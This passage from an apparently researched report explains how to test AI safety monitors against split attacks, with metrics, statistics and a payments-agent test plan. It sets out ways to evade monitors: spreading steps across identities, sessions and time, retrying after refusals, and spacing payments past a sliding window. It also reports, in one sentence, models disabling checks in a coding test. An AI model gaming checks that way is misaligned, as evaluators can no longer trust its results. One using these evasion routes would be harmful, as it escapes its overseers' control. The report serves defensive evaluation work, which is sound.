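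People can also sell their identities. *Clear Human Web* (2026) describes Idena, a network that verified its members as human by testing them all at the same time. Operators still gathered members into hidden pools, at best paying them for access to their accounts, and by May 2022 only 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of the accounts. Strict identity checks also exclude honest people who lack the required documents or devices.

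Suppose a usable identity costs an attacker $25. At that price, the roughly 24,000 accounts behind the three campaigns Anthropic reported in February 2026 would cost $600,000, but a task split into seven requests, each from a different identity, would cost only $175. If the monitor refuses most requests and each retry needs a new identity, the same task might take 70 identities and cost $1,750. Identity costs and refusals work better together, but neither is likely to stop a well-funded attacker who needs only a few answers.

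Narrower permissions instead make answers harder to combine. A company could let an outside researcher run approved calculations on the staff survey inside the company's own system, rather than sending a copy. The researcher would then be unable to match individual answers against the directory, no matter which account had obtained it. This is much harder for a general-purpose chatbot, because its answers are usually text that anyone can copy.

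### Agents that act through one operator's system

The result does not apply when all of an agent's actions pass through one operator's system, because the operator's records show which instruction each step served and where its output went. The operator can therefore distinguish one agent collecting A, B and C from three unrelated agents collecting one piece each.

Sun and colleagues included a reference monitor that knew who would combine the answers. It blocked only the request that would complete a task, which stopped every attack without refusing any matched benign request. It also knew exactly what each request supplied, which a real operator would not know. An operator therefore still has to recognise harmful combinations in a long record. Better models and rules can improve that recognition, but they cannot reveal what strangers do with the answers they receive. The operator can also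 count the agent's failed attempts and stop it after a few, since the agent can't return as a new customer.

This advantage lasts only while the record is complete. If the agent can send documents to outsiders or get help from another company's model, someone can combine the pieces where the operator has no record. The operator also has to join the records of agents that work together. In the Hugging Face incident, a monitor that followed each agent separately would have missed much of what the agents did together. The operator could merge their records because it knew all the agents were its own.

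## How to test a monitor against split actions

A monitor may miss a split action even when the operator records everything its agents do. Testers can check for this by carrying out split actions with a harmless stand-in for the forbidden outcome, such as moving marked dummy records out of the company.

Government guidance covers only parts of such a test. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK AI Security Institute, recommends that a developer first state what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers it has in mind. The developer then lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments and decides whether all this is enough. The institute also recommends that outsiders gather or review the evidence.

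None of these steps is specific to splitting. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, excludes both safeguard testing and agent evaluations. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, written for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) describe validated methods for monitoring AI systems in use as "nascent". They also found that practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance. MeriTalk reported that CAISI asked companies in January 2026 how they measure the security of their agents. For now, a team has to assemble its own procedure from research on monitors and government tests of related problems.

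### Choosing a harmless outcome

The stand-in should be something a program can check. For additive splitting, a team could put 1,200 invented customer records into a copy of the company's database and open an outside mailbox it controls. If the agent may export up to 500 records at a time, the forbidden outcome could be more than 1,000 of the invented records arriving in that mailbox.

The team should count the records in the mailbox instead of relying on the agent's account of what it did. In its evaluations, CAISI found models that exploited gaps in automated scoring, for example by disabling the checks in a coding test.

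Each invented record needs a mark, such as a customer number from a list that only the scoring program holds. A visible label like "TEST" would let the monitor recognise the campaign by the label alone. It could also change the agent's behaviour, since models sometimes detect that someone is evaluating them, as Rao and colleagues note.

For compositional splitting, the team could create one file that matches codes to invented names and another that matches the same codes to colours. The forbidden outcome is that one outside recipient can match names to colours. The monitor's instructions must specify that this pairing is confidential, because a language model would otherwise have no basis for flagging it. Harmless stand-ins lack the alarming words found in some real attacks, so the results apply more directly to monitors that check totals or written rules than to monitors that judge content.

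Before testing the monitor, the team should confirm four things:

- A check that judges one step at a time allows each step when the tester runs it alone, from a clean start.
- With the monitor off, all the steps together reach the forbidden outcome.
- If the tester leaves out any step, they don't.
- The monitor blocks the same action when the tester attempts it in one step.

Three exports of 400 records meet these conditions. Together they deliver 1,200 records, any two deliver only 800, and a single export of 1,200 exceeds the limit.

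Skipping the second check can make a monitor look much better than it is. Of the 491 tasks that Sun and colleagues screened, 229 would have failed this check, because the pieces or the assembled program didn't work even with no monitor present. If a test had included those tasks, the monitor could have gotten credit for stopping attacks that would have failed anyway.

### Varying the split and the traffic

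A monitor that catches three exports in an hour may miss the same three over a month. The team should vary the number of steps, the time between them, the number of sessions and accounts, and the amount of harmless work in between. With four settings for steps, four for time, two for sessions, three for accounts and three for harmless work, there are 288 combinations. Starting from one simple case and changing one factor at a time takes 12 tests and shows where the monitor begins to fail. The team can then add a few combinations that look especially hard to detect, such as slow exports from several accounts.

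How a split attack is spread across conversations can affect detection more than the task does. Brown and colleagues tested the same monitor on two versions of split attacks on security exercises. At modest false positive rates, the monitor caught essentially all the attacks that stayed within one conversation, but only about 20% of those spread over several conversations.

A team can test a month-long campaign in less than a month by running the agent and the monitor on a simulated clock, as long as every log and time limit uses that clock. The monitor's memory should already contain ordinary traffic when the test begins, because the relevant earlier steps would be unrealistically easy to find in an otherwise empty memory.

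The team then inserts the campaigns at random points in a stream of harmless activity. Brown and colleagues repeated their test five times with new samples of harmless traffic. Their monitor's recall fell as the amount of harmless traffic grew, so a team should also test several ratios of harmless to harmful activity and be cautious about applying the results to a service where harm is far rarer.

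The company's own past traffic is the most realistic background for a test, if its privacy rules allow that use. It may contain real violations that nobody noticed, so a person should examine each alarm on this traffic before counting it as false.

### Matched benign requests

Ordinary traffic alone is not enough to test a monitor for false positives. Suppose 200 of 100,000 harmless requests are exports of customer records, and a monitor blocks every export and nothing else. It stops every campaign that needs an export, and its overall false positive rate is only 0.2%, even though it blocks all the legitimate exports.

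The test needs matching benign requests for every step of the campaign. If the campaign exports 400 records to an outside address, other users should export 400 records to outside addresses for legitimate reasons. Some harmless users should also carry out a sequence that resembles the campaign, such as three exports to three unrelated clients. If the monitor blocks these users as often as it blocks the testers, it is reacting to exports in general.

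The team should set separate limits on how often the monitor wrongly blocks matched requests and ordinary ones. Sun and colleagues found that some settings of their adapted TwinGate monitor looked acceptable on matched requests but blocked 43% to 63% of ordinary traffic.

#### How a shared prefix gave away the answer

Matched benign requests can spoil a test if they differ from the attacker's requests in an irrelevant way. In the study by Sun and colleagues, all 11,393 matched benign requests began with the same 162 characters, while none of the attacker's original requests did. The method for writing harmless versions had added a long background passage that began with those characters.

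The table shows how well the monitors' scores separated the attacker's original requests from the matched benign ones, before and after the researchers removed this added text. The figures are AUCs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Monitor | With the added text | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Word-pattern classifier | 0.9999 | 0.489 |
| Matching requests to known pieces | 0.9999 | 0.512 |
| Adapted clustering monitor | 0.998 | 0.502 |
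| Running summary | 0.991 | 0.533 |
| Language model with task descriptions | 0.972 | 0.519 |
| Guard model | 0.659 | 0.499 |

Four of the monitors used a language model that read only the first 400 characters of each request. For 2,488 of the 2,491 matched benign requests in the evaluation, those characters came entirely from the background passage, so the model never reached the question. The near-perfect scores therefore did not come from understanding the requests. A monitor that relied on the passage to identify benign requests would fail if an attacker copied it or an honest user left it out.

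Sun and colleagues swapped roles to keep the flaw from determining their main results. For each piece of a task, they collected interchangeable requests and ran 64 rounds, using a different one as the attacker's request each time. Each request was used as the attacker's about equally often, so its origin no longer indicated its role. The word-pattern classifier then blocked the attacker's requests only 1.04 times as often as the matched benign ones.

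A team can look for such clues by training a simple classifier on superficial features, such as the first 100 characters, length, time of day and account age. If the classifier can separate the testers' requests from the matched benign ones, the team should repair the data before testing any monitor. Here the clue was obvious because the first 100 characters were identical in every matched benign request.

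Who wrote a request can also indicate which group it belongs to. The word-pattern classifier tended to score requests from the attacker's language model as less suspicious than requests from the model that wrote most of the harmless versions. The same people or models should therefore write both the attack requests and the harmless ones.

The team should also check what text the monitor receives. An inherited setting limited the adapted TwinGate to the first 64 tokens, less than 5% of a typical request. Its AUC for distinguishing requests for protected pieces from ordinary traffic was 0.47, slightly worse than chance. The AUC rose to 0.78 after the researchers fixed the input.

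### What to report

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Recall per campaign | Share of campaigns in which the monitor blocks or flags at least one necessary step |
| Completed campaigns | Share that reach the forbidden outcome anyway |
| Harm before detection | Records or dollars that get through before the first effective block, using the full amount for missed campaigns |
| False positives per request | Share of harmless requests blocked, given separately for matched and ordinary ones |
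| False positives per user | Share of honest users blocked at least once in a stated period |
| Latency | Added delay for a typical request and for the slowest 1% |
| Accumulation unit | What the monitor adds up over, and the evidence that links steps to it |
| Behaviour after a block | Results when testers retry, reword, wait, or open a new session or account |
| New task families | All the other measures, for kinds of task that played no part in tuning |

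A monitor's recall can differ considerably from the share of campaigns it stops, because an attacker might reword a refused request and still finish. An alarm that only notifies staff doesn't stop the agent until someone acts on it, so the team should count the harm done until the agent can no longer continue.

The number of steps before detection is a poor measure of harm when some steps matter more than others, so Brown and colleagues also labelled the stages of each attack. On average, a standard monitor caught attacks confined to one conversation while the attacker was still gaining access, but caught attacks spread over several conversations only when the break-in was nearly complete.

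False positive rates per request and per user measure different things. If errors are spread evenly across users, even a low rate per request will affect many of them over time. If errors fall mostly on a few people whose work resembles an attack, fewer users are affected, but those users may be unable to do their jobs.

Averages can also hide the most serious failures. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests in which attackers planted instructions in data that an agent read. Across five goals, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but the goals ranged from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program. A team testing a monitor should therefore report results separately for each forbidden outcome.

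The same tests show why the results should include behaviour after a block. When CAISI repeated each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. These attacks did not involve splitting, but retries can also help a split campaign. In tests by Sun and colleagues, one retry often removed almost all the protection that the monitors provided.

### Fixed thresholds and adaptive testers

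The team must choose the monitor's thresholds before the final test. Otherwise the team can pick whichever setting happens to work best on the test campaigns, which no operator can do for future attacks.

Sun and colleagues measured how large this advantage can be. They set thresholds on one group of task families and then tested the monitors on 11 new families. They allowed monitors to wrongly refuse up to 10% of matched requests. The best monitor that stayed within the limits left attack success at 99%. When they set the thresholds on the new families instead, the best monitor left it at 60%.

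False positives were just as hard to predict. The monitors' thresholds were meant to limit refusals of matched benign requests to 1%, but on the new families, the monitor that matched requests to known pieces refused 4.6%, and the language model with task descriptions refused 19.0%. The running summary also refused far more than 1%.

To avoid this problem, a team can divide its task families into four groups: one for building the monitor, one for testers to practise on, one for setting thresholds and one for the final test. Rewordings of the same task must stay in the same group. Ideally, someone outside the team keeps the final group secret. NIST's programme for evaluating AI models also tests them on data that their developers cannot access, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* (2026).

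The monitor should stay fixed during the final test, but the testers should be free to adapt their attacks. Real attackers study the system they are attacking, and testing with a fixed list of old attacks mostly measures whether the developer has seen the list. In the hijacking tests, CAISI and UK AISI developed new attacks against a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on some tasks and tested them on others. The success rate rose from 11% for the strongest existing attack to 81% for the strongest new one.

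CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 hijacking attempts against 13 leading models, and at least one attempt succeeded against each model. With that many attempts, a single success is weak evidence of how often a model fails. The team should therefore state how many attempts, accounts and hours its testers had.

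How much the testers know also affects the result. Brown and colleagues let their testers see the monitor's scores and gave them separate copies of it whose memory they could reset, which is a good way to find weaknesses quickly. In the final test, however, the memory should persist, since real attackers can't erase the monitor's record of their failed attempts. If the team changes the monitor after seeing the final results, it needs new tasks for the next final test.

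### How many campaigns and users

A perfect result on a small test proves less than it seems to. If a monitor misses a share p of campaigns, the chance that it misses none of n independent ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate still consistent with a perfect result, at 95% confidence, is the p that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

For 100 campaigns, this is about 3%. The same calculation applies to false positives.

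| Result | Upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 misses in 100 campaigns | 3.0% |
| 2 misses in 100 campaigns | 6.2% |
| 0 misses in 300 campaigns | 1.0% |
| 0 alarms in 3,000 clean sessions | 0.10% |
| 1 alarm in 3,000 clean sessions | 0.16% |

A team that wants to show a false positive rate below 0.1% therefore needs about 3,000 clean sessions without an alarm. If one of the sessions raises an alarm, the team needs about 4,750. The service in the first section needed a rate of 0.008% for half of its alerts to be real. Showing that rate would take about 37,500 clean sessions without an alarm.

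These limits assume independent sessions, but one person's sessions tend to resemble one another. If each user contributes m sessions and the correlation between the results of one user's sessions is r, then n sessions are worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. Take 3,000 sessions from 100 users, with 30 sessions each. At a correlation of 0.1, they are worth about 770 independent sessions, and a test without alarms shows only that the false positive rate is below about 0.4%. If every session from the same user gives the same result, they are worth 100, and the limit is 3%.

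Repeating campaigns has the same weakness. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* separates variation between test questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question. For n different campaigns run k times each, the standard error of the measured recall is

√((V + W/k) / n),

where V is the variance between campaigns and W the variance between runs of the same campaign. More runs reduce only the second part.

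For example, if V is 0.12 and W is 0.04, running 100 campaigns once each gives a standard error of 4.0 percentage points. Running each campaign ten times reduces it only to 3.5 points, while running 1,000 different campaigns once each would reduce it to 1.3.

Sun and colleagues replayed 2,491 matched benign requests 512 times each, producing 1,275,392 results. They based their uncertainty estimates on the 19 groups of related tasks from which the requests came, rather than treating each result as an independent observation.

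### A test plan for a payments agent

Suppose a company's agent pays suppliers, and any purchase above $500 needs a manager's approval. A supplier's new bank details also need a manager's confirmation before the agent pays into the new account. The team wants to compare four monitors:

- A per-step limit blocks any unapproved payment above $500.
- A sliding total blocks a payment that would bring unapproved payments to one supplier name above $1,000 in seven days.
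- A combination rule blocks payment to a supplier whose bank details have changed until a manager confirms the change.
- A history-reading monitor gives a language model the orders, approvals, messages and payments from the past 30 days, including those from earlier sessions.

The test uses a copy of the payments system, invented suppliers and a simulated bank, so no real money moves. The two forbidden outcomes are paying in full for a $1,200 purchase that no manager approved and paying into a changed bank account that no manager confirmed. The scoring program checks the simulated bank's records against a list of genuine approvals that the agent cannot edit.

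The table shows what each monitor should do with the same sequences. These are predictions from the rules, not measured results.

| Sequence | Harmful? | Per-step limit | Sliding total | Combination rule | History-reading monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One payment of $1,200 | Yes | Blocks | Blocks | Allows | Should block |
| One $1,200 order, paid as three payments of $400 on one day | Yes | Allows | Blocks the third | Allows | Should block |
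| The same payments, eight days apart | Yes | Allows | Allows | Allows | May block |
| The same payments on one day, to three supplier names with one bank account | Yes | Allows | Allows | Allows | May block |
| Unconfirmed change of bank details, then $400 in a later session | Yes | Allows | Allows | Blocks | Should block |
| Three separate $400 orders from one supplier on one day | No | Allows | Blocks the third | Allows | Should allow |
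| Confirmed change of bank details, then $400 | No | Allows | Allows | Allows | Should allow |

The sliding total can't distinguish a $1,200 order paid in three parts from three separate $400 orders, because the payments are identical. The history-reading monitor also reads the orders, so it could tell them apart, but only a test can show how reliably it does. In the harmful case, the sliding total stops the purchase after $800 has been paid, and the team should report that amount as harm before detection.

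A few runs of each sequence are enough to check that the first three monitors follow their rules. Their false positive rates depend on the company's business, so the team should replay a year of real payments and count how many legitimate ones each rule would have blocked. The history-reading monitor needs a much larger test. A reasonable plan would use 100 purchases for each of the four split patterns, varying the products, amounts and wording, with a matched harmless case for each purchase. If the monitor missed none of the 100 in one pattern, its miss rate for that pattern would probably be below 3%.

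The number of users limits what the company can show about false positives. If 300 employees use the agent and none triggers a false alarm, the false positive rate per user could still be as high as 1% among similar employees elsewhere or in the future. A longer replay covers more of each employee's work but adds no new people. It does help if the company only wants to know about its current 300 employees. NIST draws the same distinction between performance on a fixed set and on a wider population.

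The first round should run all four monitors in the background, where they record verdicts without blocking anything. A block would change the agent's next steps, so the monitors would no longer be tested on the same sequences. Using the same sequences also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the history-reading monitor catches 80 of 100 campaigns and the sliding total catches 70, with 14 caught only by the first and 4 only by the second. The standard error of the ten-point difference is about four percentage points, compared with about six if each monitor were tested on a separate set of 100 campaigns.

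In the second round, the monitors block payments, first one monitor at a time and then all four together. After each block, testers try again by rewording the order, waiting or starting a new session. The matched harmless users also retry, since a monitor that stops a tester's second attempt may stop an honest employee's too. The combined run matters because one monitor can catch what another misses, but each monitor also adds false alarms.

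Finally, the team tells a new group of testers the rules and gives them two weeks and a fixed number of attempts. The testers will probably soon find that payments eight days apart avoid the seven-day total. The team could respond by adding a second limit of $1,000 over 30 days and by totaling payments by bank account as well as by supplier name. Both changes would stop more split purchases, but the longer window would also block payments to a supplier who delivers $400 of goods every week. The team would then have to replay the year of real payments with the new limits and repeat the final test with purchases that neither it nor the testers had used before.
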